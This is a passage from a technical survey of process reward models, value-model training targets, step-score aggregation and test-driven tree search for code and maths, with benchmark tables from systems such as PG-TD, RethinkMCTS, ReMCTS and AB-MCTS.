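### Noise in automatic labels

A step's automatic label depends on the model that completes the solution from it, even though the step's correctness does not. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that this causes errors in both directions. Suppose that one continuation in ten succeeds, and that a step gets a hard label of 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. With eight continuations, a correct step is labeled 0 in 43% of cases if the rest of the problem is hard enough to produce this success rate. A wrong step is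 labeled 1 in 57% of cases if the completer succeeds equally often by repairing the mistake or guessing the answer. Using 64 continuations nearly always gives the correct step the right label, but it also nearly always gives the wrong step a 1.

Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels from four continuations were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell when they used more continuations. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the label noise mainly to the limits of the model that writes the continuations. Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing problem but are imprecise, since an estimate of 0.375 from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.17.

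Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each:

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgments by another language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three models rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. Best-of-8 only checks final answers, so it doesn't penalise a scorer for approving bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. The differences in the Best-of-8 column are also small, and majority vote beat all three models with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that some published process reward models had come to behave like outcome models. Four of them each gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than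 40% of solutions.

One way to filter training data for a reward model is to keep a solution only if the first error located using continuations matches the one located by a judge model. In the first test, this removed about 60% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger filtered set scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% with best-of-8.

Filtering also affected whether hard or soft labels worked better. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after filtering. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a model trained on soft labels classified steps with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. The teams used different models, data and tests, so it's hard to say which of these explains the disagreement.

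Some of this noise is a problem only for a process reward model. Xie and colleagues object that the labels change with the policy model, but a value model's labels should change with it. Zhang and colleagues note that training a process reward model on continuations introduces value estimation into it. This could help steer a search if the completer is about as capable as the policy model.

Step labels can also come from formal checks or from another model. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses checks in Lean to label steps, then trains a verifier that reads only natural language. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label steps in tasks that involve looking up information. In a human audit of 50 trajectories, agreement with QwQ-32B's labels was 84%. In a separate audit by a frontier model, agreement was high on answers (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only slightly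 above chance on intermediate reasoning (κ = 0.12).

### Regression targets for a value model

A value model can learn from complete solutions without extra continuations. Feng and colleagues trained theirs to predict a target z_t from s_t, the text up to the end of step t, by minimising the squared error (v(s_t) − z_t)². With a *Monte Carlo target*, z_t is the solution's final result, so every step of a wrong solution gets the same low target, including the good steps before the mistake. The average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, so with enough similar examples the model approaches the true success rate.

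*Temporal-difference learning* uses the model's own estimate one step later as the target. A method called TD(λ) blends the two:

z_t = (1 − λ) · v(s_{t+1}) + λ · z_{t+1}.

At the last step, v and z are the actual result. Suppose a three-step solution ends in a wrong answer, scored 0, and the model currently values the first two steps together at 0.6. The target after the first step is 0.6 if λ = 0, 0.3 if λ = 0.5, and 0 if λ = 1, which is the Monte Carlo target. A low λ makes the target less sensitive to luck in a single solution but more sensitive to the model's current errors.

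The amount of data used to train the value model also affects accuracy. When Feng and colleagues used a third as many sampled solutions, the accuracy of MCTS-α on GSM8K fell from 52.7% to 49.7%.

*PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that also measures progress, following an earlier system, ReST-MCTS*. The value starts at 0. A correct step adds (1 − v)/(m + 1), where v is the value before the step and m is the smallest number of steps still needed after it. In a solution with four correct and necessary steps, the value rises to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A wrong step subtracts the same amount. One weakness is that a correct but useless step also earns credit. For example, if the value is 0.25 and three more steps are needed both before and after such a step, the value rises to 0.44. Cheng and colleagues then sort the values into five classes, from "Bad" to "Perfect", because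 they expect classes to generalise better than exact numbers when training data is scarce.

A search can also combine scorers. Wei and colleagues describe AlphaLLM, which uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward.

### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model gives a solution one score per step, but ranking solutions requires a single number. The usual choices are the last score, the minimum, the product and the mean. Here is how they rank two four-step solutions:

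| Rule | First solution: 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.95 | Second solution: 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.95 | 0.80 | first |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.80 | second |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.41 | first |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.80 | first |

The second solution scores higher only under the minimum, because the minimum depends only on the weakest step. The last score doesn't include the 0.6, and under the other rules the three strong steps make up for it.

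Multiplying the step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, which is how *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines it. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct. Labels that stop at the first error, like most of those in PRM800K, suit this definition. But the product penalises length. If every step scores 0.95, a 5-step solution gets 0.77 and a 20-step solution gets 0.36, even if the longer one only spells out more of the working. In a tree, the product also favours shallow nodes over deep ones.

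Value scores need a different rule because each one already estimates the chance that the complete solution will succeed. If that chance is 0.5 after the first step, 0.7 after the second and 0.9 after the last, the solution should score 0.9, but the product of the three scores is only 0.315. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on continuations, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on judgments by people or language models. By this reasoning, the minimum used by Wang and colleagues and the product used by Luo and colleagues were poorly suited to their labels.

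The choice among the four rules often matters little. When Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, ranking by the product solved 78.2% of problems and ranking by the minimum solved 77.6%. Treating neutral steps as negative changed the result by less than a percentage point, so information about progress hardly helped to rank complete solutions. It might help more in a search, which chooses between unfinished solutions.

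Cinquin and colleagues compared the rules on 23 mathematics benchmarks, choosing among eight solutions with the 7-billion-parameter model from Zhang and colleagues. The last score gave 72.7%, the minimum 72.2%, the mean 72.1% and the product 72.0%, with no significant differences. The sum, which rewards extra steps, and the maximum, which counts only the best step, were clearly worse at 67.6% and 68.8%. The choice of score also made little difference in beam search, which gave 71.8% when it ranked partial solutions by their latest score and 71.9% when it used the cumulative score. Cinquin and colleagues also found that the scores are poor estimates of value, especially early in a solution, which limits how much a better formula can help.

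### Prompted scorers and judges that reason

The table shows the gap Feng and colleagues found in 2023 between prompted scorers and their trained value model. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B wrote the steps in each case. The last three rows use the same breadth-first search and differ only in the source of the scores.

| Source of the scores | GSM8K | Game24 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one solution, no search) | 41.4% | 12.7% |
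| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained as a value model | 52.5% | 64.8% |

Searching with scores from a prompted Llama model was worse than not searching. The trained value model's lead over GPT-3.5 as a scorer was much larger on Game24, where correct arithmetic is little evidence that 24 can still be reached. When GPT-3.5 wrote the steps, this lead shrank to 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on Game24. The value model had been trained on Llama's solutions, so GPT-3.5's steps were outside its training data.

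These results come from 2023 models. Prompted judges improved greatly once language models learned to reason at length before answering. In the ProcessBench results that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2025, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training as a scorer. Their best process reward model scored 78.3, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length first, scored 61.9.

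A judge that reasons first isn't always more reliable. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, scored 71.5 overall, compared with 61.2 for the larger, non-reasoning Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On olympiad problems, it located the first error in 61.4% of faulty solutions, against 38.7% for Qwen2.5. But it accepted only 54.6% of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5 accepted 92.6%. In a tree search, rejecting correct solutions would steer computation away from good branches.

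More recent systems use written judgments to score steps. In *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to PRISM-MCTS, a prompted model writes a note of up to 12 words on each step and then scores it +1, 0 or −1. Any step that depends on a wrong one also gets −1. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) uses DeepSeek-GRM-16B, a reward model that reasons about written criteria, to score steps during Monte Carlo tree search for fact-checking. Its criteria include whether the evidence directly supports a step and whether the step relies on speculation. Changing the criteria for such a scorer requires new instructions, whereas a conventional process reward model would need new labels and more training.

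A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring generates extra text. If a step is 25 tokens long, expanding a node into six steps takes 150 tokens. A conventional process reward model reads those steps and generates no text. A judge that writes a 12-word note on each step, or about 16 tokens, would add roughly 100 tokens. A judge that reasons for 500 tokens about each step would add 3,000, or 20 times as much text as the policy model wrote. The search could use those 3,000 tokens to expand about 20 more nodes, so the judge has to be much better than a conventional reward model to be worth using at every node. The extra text is easier to justify when scoring a few complete candidates at the end.

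## Scoring programs by running tests

A reward model can only estimate whether a piece of reasoning is correct. If the solution is a program, though, the search can run it and compare its output with the correct output. This shows whether the program works on the tested inputs, but not on others.

### Visible and hidden tests

Researchers split each problem's tests into visible and hidden tests. The search can run the visible tests any number of times, but researchers use the hidden tests only to score the program the search returns. Without this split, a program that stored the expected outputs would get a perfect score.

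The number of visible tests differs between experiments. In *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made half of the tests visible on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. In *ReMCTS*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made only one test per problem visible on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

Papers report results as *strict accuracy*, the share of problems for which the returned program passes every hidden test, or as *pass rate*, the average share of hidden tests passed. The pass rate is usually much higher because partly working programs get credit. The figures below are strict accuracy unless otherwise noted.

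Tests only work on complete programs. Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers and prints the total on its last line. Without that line it prints nothing and fails every test, even if the rest is right. A partial program therefore needs a rollout before the search can score it, and even a good start can get 0 if the rollout contains a mistake. The search also needs a time limit for running each program, since a generated program may never stop. In ReMCTS the limit is five seconds for Python.

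### PG-TD: a tree of tokens

Zhang and colleagues called their 2023 system PG-TD, for Planning-Guided Transformer Decoding. A node holds the problem description and the program so far, and each move adds one token. One iteration has five steps:

1. Starting at the root, follow the child with the highest selection score until reaching a node without children.
2. Add the three most likely next tokens as its children. A token drawn at random could easily cause a syntax error.
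3. Complete the program from the selected node with beam search. At the default beam width of 1, this means adding the most likely token every time.
4. Run the finished program on the visible tests. The reward is the share it passes.
5. Pass the reward up the tree, with each step keeping the highest reward found below it. The team found that this worked better than averaging.

When the budget runs out, PG-TD returns the program with the highest reward.

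The selection score is a variant of PUCT:

Q(s, a) + β(s) · P(s, a) · √( ln N(s) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) ), where β(s) = c + ln( (N(s) + 11) / 10 ).

The best of the three values tried for c was 4. With that setting, β rises from about 4 to about 7 over 256 visits, so exploration gains weight even in a short search.

PG-TD uses caching to avoid repeating much of this work. A node's most likely child always has the same greedy completion as the node itself, so one child in three can reuse a stored program instead of needing a new one. PG-TD also stores the next-token probabilities that beam search has already computed. On 100 problems, the two caches together cut the running time from 2,206 seconds to 1,312. Storing programs alone cut it to 1,431 seconds.

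The table shows results with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on APPS. CodeContests is a set of competition problems. "Sampling then filtering" is best-of-N with the visible tests as the verifier. It had the same budget as PG-TD, 256 generations per problem. The beam-search baseline ran no tests.

| Method | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 5.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
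| Sampling then filtering | 13.8% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 3.64% |
| PG-TD | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 4.85% |

Most of PG-TD's improvement over beam search came from generating many programs and testing them, which filtering also does, and the tree search added little. Of the 165 problems in CodeContests, PG-TD solved eight and filtering solved six. On the 1,000 introductory problems, filtering solved seven more than PG-TD.

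Tree search helped most when the budget was small. After generating ten programs per introductory problem, PG-TD returned a correct one for 8.1% of problems, compared with 6.5% for filtering. After 100 programs, the gap had narrowed to 11.6% versus 11.4%. By then PG-TD had found a correct program for 27.3% of the problems, but it returned a correct one for fewer than half of these. With 512 generations, filtering also overtook PG-TD on the interview problems, but not on the competition problems or CodeContests.

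PG-TD needed only a few visible tests to get most of the benefit. On 500 introductory problems, beam search had an accuracy of 4.2%. PG-TD reached 7.4% with one visible test, 13.4% with three, 14.2% with five, and 14.8% with half of all the tests, about ten per problem.

These models are very weak by current standards, but later experiments ran PG-TD on stronger ones. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B on 300 APPS problems, with at most five visible tests each. A single sample solved 25.7%, best-of-16 solved 36.3%, and PG-TD with 16 rollouts solved 42.0%. On TACO, another set of competition problems, the figures were 21.0%, 24.3% and 35.0%. PG-TD's lead over simple filtering was much larger than in 2023, although the two methods may have used different numbers of tokens for the same number of rollouts.

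### What one failed test does to the score

The simplest reward is 1 for a program that passes every visible test and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine of ten tests then scores 0, the same as one that crashes immediately. Until some program passes every test, every value in the tree is 0, and selection depends only on the prior and the visit counts. This makes the reward a poor guide for the search. It is still a reasonable stopping rule, because once a program passes every visible test, no other program can score higher on them.

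When programs are scored by the share of tests they pass, one that passes 90% scores 0.9, which draws the search back to the same part of the tree. This helps if the program uses the right method but mishandles one special case, such as an empty list. The score is misleading if the program is hopeless and the tests are easy. In one of the PG-TD examples, the task is to decide whether a person travelling at speed S can cover D metres in T minutes. Sampling then filtering returned a program that never divided the distance by the speed, yet it passed 62.5% of the tests. Random guessing would pass about half, since the only possible answers were "Yes" and "No".

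The share of tests passed also depends less on which tests are visible than an all-or-nothing reward does. Suppose a program is wrong on 10% of all inputs, and the visible tests are ten inputs drawn at random. The program passes all ten, and so gets an all-or-nothing reward of 1 rather than 0, with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The share passed averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

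Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, compare such scores by their signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean divided by the variance. In this example, the ratio is 90 for the share passed and 0.54 for the all-or-nothing reward. They prove that the softer score's ratio is higher by a factor of at least m², where m is the number of independently drawn test suites (here, ten single tests). In their experiments, soft scores also led to better choices of program. But a steadier score isn't necessarily stricter. The program in the example is wrong, and the all-or-nothing reward rejects it 65% of the time.

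Several programs often pass every visible test, and neither reward can separate them, so some systems add a language model's judgement of the code. *RethinkMCTS* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses this judgement only when a program passes all the visible tests, and sets the reward to 0.8 plus 0.2 times the judgement. ReMCTS always includes it, and its reward is 0.6 times the share of tests passed, plus 0.2 times a score for whether the program runs properly, plus 0.2 times the judgement.

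The table applies these rules to four made-up programs, all of which run without crashing. It assumes that judgements range from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Passes 0 of 10, judged 0.4 | Passes 9 of 10, judged 0.4 | Passes 10 of 10, judged 0.4 | Passes 10 of 10, judged 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share passed | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| RethinkMCTS | 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
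| ReMCTS | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The RethinkMCTS rule oddly scores a program that fails one test in ten above one that passes them all but gets a judgement below 0.5. ReMCTS ranks these four programs sensibly, but it could also put a failing program first if the model judged that program much more favourably. To guard against this, ReMCTS accepts a program as finished only if it passes every visible test.

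### Planning before coding

Many branches in a token tree differ only in details such as a variable name. Later systems branch on ideas instead. In RethinkMCTS, each node adds a *thought*, a sentence or two about how to solve the problem. The model proposes up to three next thoughts and rates how reasonable each is, and this rating replaces the token probability in the selection rule. To score a thought, the model writes a complete program that follows all the thoughts so far, and the search runs it on the visible tests.

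If the program fails a test, RethinkMCTS looks for the cause in an *execution trace*, a record of what happened while the program ran. It divides the program into blocks of code that always run from start to finish and records how the variables change in each one. The model uses this record to mark each block as right or wrong, then rewrites the latest thought based on those marks. The search continues from the new version. Earlier thoughts stay unchanged because rewriting one would invalidate the scores collected from its other branches.

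Li and colleagues report that this correction step raised the visible pass rate of all the programs in the tree from 10.0% to 15.6% on introductory APPS problems. The effect on final accuracy is less clear. With GPT-4o-mini, RethinkMCTS solved 59, 49 and 28 out of 100 problems at the three APPS levels, compared with 55, 47 and 27 for Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that searches over thoughts without feedback from running the code.

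The later AdverMCTS experiments compared RethinkMCTS with a search that uses the same kind of test results but leaves wrong thoughts in place. Correcting those thoughts added only 0.2 points on APPS with Qwen3-4B and 0.3 with Qwen3-8B, but 2.7 and 3.7 points on TACO. Planning in words and using test results probably matter more than correcting the thoughts.

In *RPM-MCTS*, Lin, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) try to judge a step before running any code. They took 11,038 solved problems from the training sets of APPS and CodeContests and had Claude Sonnet 3.7 describe each solution as a series of steps. For each new step, the search finds the most similar partial solution in this collection and adds half the similarity score to the UCT-style selection score. It also drops new steps that are nearly identical to others at the same node.

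The model writes the remaining steps of the solution and turns them into a program. If the program fails, the model identifies the first wrong step, and the search adds the steps before it to the tree, so even a failed attempt can add several nodes. The final reward combines the share of visible tests the program passes with the model's evaluation.

The stored solutions accounted for a small part of the gain. Without them, average accuracy fell by 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.0 for Qwen3-235B and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Removing the test reward lowered accuracy more than removing any other component. The same paper also reports results for SRA-MCTS, an earlier tree search that uses the model's own ratings of its steps. With Qwen3-235B it averaged 61.7%, below the 64.6% for a single answer. Lin and colleagues found that the model overrated its steps on easy problems and ended the search too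 soon.

ReMCTS searches over code again, with a whole program at each node. It records why earlier programs failed and includes the relevant notes in the prompt when the model writes a new version. The table lists results for all three systems, each using visible tests. HumanEval is the set of 164 short problems from the background section. The RPM-MCTS rows average over 1,142 problems from six test sets. Gains are in percentage points and are calculated from unrounded figures.

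| System | Model | Benchmark | Single answer | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RethinkMCTS | GPT-3.5-turbo | APPS introductory | 29% | 45% | 16 |
| RethinkMCTS | GPT-3.5-turbo | HumanEval | 70.1% | 89.0% | 18.9 |
| RethinkMCTS | GPT-4o-mini | APPS introductory | 35% | 59% | 24 |
| RethinkMCTS | GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval | 87.2% | 94.5% | 7.3 |
| RPM-MCTS | Qwen3-8B | six test sets | 52.1% | 64.0% | 11.9 |
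| RPM-MCTS | Qwen3-235B | six test sets | 64.6% | 72.3% | 7.7 |
| RPM-MCTS | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | six test sets | 67.3% | 78.1% | 10.9 |
| ReMCTS | Qwen3-8B | HumanEval | 79.9% | 93.9% | 14.0 |
| ReMCTS | Qwen3-8B | MBPP | 64.2% | 74.2% | 10.1 |
| ReMCTS | Qwen3-14B | MBPP | 67.0% | 65.6% | −1.4 |
| ReMCTS | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | HumanEval | 80.5% | 98.8% | 18.3 |
| ReMCTS | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MBPP | 72.6% | 81.0% | 8.4 |

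In every row, the search used more computation than the single answer, and in the ReMCTS rows it also had access to tests that the single answer did not have. RPM-MCTS makes a fairer comparison with respect to tests, because its baseline could read the visible tests in the prompt.

Tree search isn't always the best way to use test results. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method that repeatedly revises one program. On MBPP with visible tests, this method scored 82.0% with Qwen3-8B and 94.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, well above ReMCTS. On HumanEval, ReMCTS scored higher with both models.

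### When nobody supplies tests

ReMCTS has a second mode for problems without visible tests. The model writes four simple checks from the task description, and the search combines them with other evidence, such as whether the function has the right name and a model's assessment of the code. Across five models on HumanEval and MBPP, a single attempt gave 2,050 correct answers out of 2,955. ReMCTS gave 2,292 with visible tests and 2,062 without them, so nearly all of the benefit depended on having the tests. Compared with a single attempt, ReMCTS without visible tests gained 43 correct answers on HumanEval and lost 31 on MBPP.

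Writing a test means choosing an input and working out the correct output. Finding that output is hard because it requires solving the problem for that input. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, calls the correctness of expected outputs a central challenge and notes that a test's expected output can match that of a faulty program.

One way to measure the quality of model-written tests is to check each expected output against a known correct program. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) reports that 75.6% of such tests were right on APPS and 70.8% on CodeContests. Another way is to run a correct program on a whole set of generated tests. Zhang and colleagues did this with tests that Codex, an early code model, wrote for HumanEval. The human solutions passed all their tests on 72.56% of the problems,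 so more than a quarter of the problems had at least one wrong test.

A few wrong tests distort an all-or-nothing reward much more than a reward based on the share of tests passed. If each of five tests has a 75.6% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a correct program passes all five only 25% of the time, but it still passes at least 75.6% of the tests on average. In practice the errors probably cluster on hard problems, so more of the easy problems have a fully correct set of tests.

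Even correct tests may be too easy to expose mistakes. On APPS, only 17.1% of the valid tests in the test-and-repair experiments exposed a mistake in the program under test. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured how much weak tests reduce accuracy when a system chooses among 500 programs per problem. With the best possible use of the test results, accuracy was still 5.4 points below coverage on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more hidden tests. On BigCodeBench, where correct and incorrect programs often gave the same results on every generated test, the gap was 18.6 points.

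Tests written by newer models miss mistakes too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 change requests for real software projects. The agents treated a request as done once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Depending on the model, the agents' code failed hidden tests on 16–34% of requests.

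When a model writes tests for its own code, it may repeat its misunderstandings in them. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) found this in code repairs after changes to a software interface, where a model that misread the release notes tended to write tests that matched the misreading. Tests from other models were no better on average, letting through 18.7% of wrong repairs compared with 16.1% for tests from the same model. How capable the test-writing model is seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the repair.

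A model can also judge finished code without writing tests. RethinkMCTS used GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods on programs that had passed every visible test. Generated tests gave a higher pass rate at all three APPS levels, but they didn't increase the number of fully correct programs. At the interview level, that number fell from 49 to 44 out of 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some generated tests were wrong and misled the search.

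AdverMCTS runs one tree search for programs and a second for test inputs on which programs that passed all the visible tests give different outputs. If such an input is valid and has only one correct output, at least one of those programs must be wrong. The model then uses the problem statement to judge which output is correct. On TACO, 79.9% of the resulting tests were valid. When the system instead took the most common output as correct, only 37.9% were valid, because most of the programs often made the same mistake.

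The generated tests caught 165 (57%) of 291 wrong programs that had passed every visible test. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. On APPS with Qwen3-4B, AdverMCTS solved 49.7% of problems, compared with 43.4% for a similar search that had only the visible tests. Giving that simpler search access to all the hidden tests raised its accuracy to 55.3%, so the generated tests achieved about half of that improvement. Accuracy rose when the search for tests went from one rollout per round to two, but further rollouts helped little and sometimes reduced it. Li and colleagues think a longer search finds more inputs that make the programs give different outputs but are barely valid.

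## Searching over complete solutions and their revisions

When a program fails a test, the test results often show what to fix, so a search can give the model the failed program and the results and ask for a better version. In a tree built this way, the root holds only the problem, its children are solutions written from scratch, and every node below them is a revision of its parent. Every solution is complete, so the search can score it without a rollout.

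The same kind of tree works for mathematics if something other than tests provides the scores. Wei and colleagues describe two such systems. In MCTSr (Monte Carlo tree self-refine), the language model scores its own solutions, sampling each score repeatedly to make it more robust. LLaMA-Berry trains a separate model to pick the better of two solutions.

### Between sampling and refinement

Repeated sampling only expands the root, so its tree is one level deep and it can't fix a program that is nearly right. Sequential refinement always revises the latest solution, so its tree is a single chain, and it may never recover from a bad first idea.

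Standard tree search can both write new solutions and revise existing ones, but it usually gives every node it expands the same number of children. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Inoue, Misaki and colleagues tested a version that expands each node at most once, adding five children. Of 128 solutions, it writes five from scratch, and the other 123 are revisions. If all five use a wrong method, the search can succeed only if a revision replaces that method.

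### AB-MCTS

AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search), from Sakana AI, does not fix the number of children per node. Every node gets an extra child, called a GEN node, which holds no solution and represents the option of generating another child. When the search selects the root's GEN node, the language model writes a new solution from scratch, and when it selects the GEN node of any other node, the model writes another revision of that node's solution.

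UCT can't score a GEN node, which has no children, so AB-MCTS uses *Thompson sampling*. For each option, it estimates a probability distribution for the score of the next solution. It then draws one score at random from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw. An option with few past scores has a wide distribution, so AB-MCTS sometimes chooses it even if its average score is mediocre.

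The two variants of AB-MCTS estimate these distributions differently. AB-MCTS-M uses a *mixed model*, which treats each child and all the revisions below it as one group. It assumes that the next score r from group j is

r = α_j + σ_y · ε, where α_j = μ + σ_α · ε_j.

Here α_j is the quality of the group, μ is the average quality across groups, σ_α is how much groups differ, and σ_y is how much scores vary within a group. Both ε terms are draws from a standard normal distribution. GEN counts as a new group with no scores yet, so its estimate comes entirely from the other groups. If σ_α is 0.2 and σ_y is 0.3, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 for a new group and 0.3 for a group whose quality is known.

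Good revisions raise the estimate of μ, which makes new solutions look more promising too. The search also needs a fair amount of computation, because it fits a separate model at each node on its way down the tree.

AB-MCTS-A uses *node aggregation*, which places all of a node's existing children under a single CONT ("continue") node. The search first chooses between GEN and CONT, then picks a child if it chose CONT. It updates its estimate for GEN using only the solutions GEN has produced, and its estimate for CONT using only the revisions below CONT.

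For scores between 0 and 1, one version starts each option with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. Each new score r adds r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second. The distribution's mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two. Another version uses a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and variance.

### A worked example

Suppose a programming problem has ten visible tests and a solution's score is the share it passes. The table shows five expansions of AB-MCTS-M. The scores and random draws are invented.

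| Expansion | Draws at the root | Draws inside B's branch | New solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A, from scratch | 0.3 |
| 2 | GEN 0.55, A 0.35 | – | B, from scratch | 0.6 |
| 3 | GEN 0.50, A 0.20, B 0.65 | – | C, a revision of B | 0.8 |
| 4 | GEN 0.45, A 0.40, B 0.75 | GEN 0.85, C 0.70 | D, a revision of B | 0.5 |
| 5 | GEN 0.60, A 0.10, B 0.70 | GEN 0.60, C 0.90, D 0.45 | E, a revision of C | 1.0 |

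In the third expansion, B has the highest draw and no children yet, so the model revises it. In the fourth, the search returns to B and chooses between revising C and revising B again. GEN has the higher draw, so the model revises B, and the result is worse than C. The fifth expansion goes through B to C, and the revision of C passes every test. Sequential refinement would have used its second call to revise A, and repeated sampling would never have revised B.

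AB-MCTS-A would use the same scores differently. After four expansions, solutions A and B, produced by GEN at the root, give it a Beta(1.4, 1.6) distribution, with a mean of 0.47. The revisions C and D give CONT a Beta(1.8, 1.2) distribution, with a mean of 0.60. The search would still write a new solution from scratch about 35% of the time.

### Looking for the best node

Wei and colleagues point out that the answer in a tree of revisions is a single node, rather than a whole path from the root to a leaf as in a tree of reasoning steps. The best solution may be in the middle of the tree, because a revision can be worse than the original. The search should therefore return the highest-scoring node found anywhere in the tree, instead of following the most visited branch as AlphaZero does.

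The same goal affects which branch to expand. Suppose the best score so far is 0.7. One branch always produces solutions that score 0.6, while another produces solutions that score 0.9 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The second branch averages only 0.18, but it is the only one that can improve on 0.7. The average score is therefore a poor guide, and maximum backup helps only after the search has found a solution that scores 0.9.

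AB-MCTS partly allows for this, because it draws a possible score for the next solution instead of using the average. The mixed model and the Gaussian version both estimate how much scores vary. But the Beta version can't distinguish an erratic branch from a steady one with the same average. For example, five scores of 1 and five of 0 give Beta(5.5, 5.5), and so do ten scores of 0.5.

Other systems avoid averaging in different ways. MCTSr combines a solution's own value with that of its best revision. With equal weights, a solution that scores 0.4 and has revisions scoring 0.2 and 0.8 would get a value of 0.6, so the bad revision doesn't count against it. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a search that keeps every program in one pool, picks the one with the highest PUCT-style score and has the model write one new version of it. Only the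 visit count passes up to earlier programs, so a failed revision makes the search less likely to return to them but doesn't lower their values. Performance on scientific problems levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

### How much adaptive width helps

Inoue and colleagues gave each method 128 calls per problem to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, with each call producing a complete solution. Two of their benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, contain competition programming problems and are scored by strict accuracy on hidden tests. The third, ARC-AGI, contains visual puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from a few example grids and write a program that applies it to a new one. A puzzle counts as solved if either of two submitted answers is right.

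| Benchmark and model | Repeated sampling | Standard tree search | AB-MCTS-M | AB-MCTS-A (Gaussian) | AB-MCTS-A (Beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.7% | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7% | 43.2% | 43.0% | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o | 37.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2% | 43.8% | 44.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% |
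| ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | 15.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 16.6% |

The differences on the programming benchmarks are small. AB-MCTS-M beat repeated sampling by 1.1 to 2.7 points, and with DeepSeek-V3 on LiveCodeBench it was slightly behind standard tree search. Sequential refinement was never the best method, and with GPT-4o on CodeContests it solved only 30.1% of the problems.

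On ARC-AGI, repeated sampling did best with both models, but it led the best AB-MCTS variant by at most one point on a set of 100 puzzles. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V3, repeated sampling began to level off, while AB-MCTS kept improving between 200 and 500 calls and overtook it.

Revising solutions can take more time and compute than repeated sampling with the same number of calls. A revision can't start until the earlier solution's results are available, and its prompt includes that solution and the feedback on it. Repeated sampling can make all its calls at once and doesn't need to process feedback.

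Inoue and colleagues also tested the methods on three machine-learning competitions from MLE-Bench, a benchmark based on Kaggle competitions. The model writes code that trains a predictor, and the predictor's score on validation data guides the search. The results below come from a single run of each method with GPT-4o, scored on hidden test data.

| Competition | Better result | Repeated sampling | Sequential refinement | Standard tree search | AB-MCTS-M |
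|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomad2018 (properties of materials) | lower | 0.065 | 0.059 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
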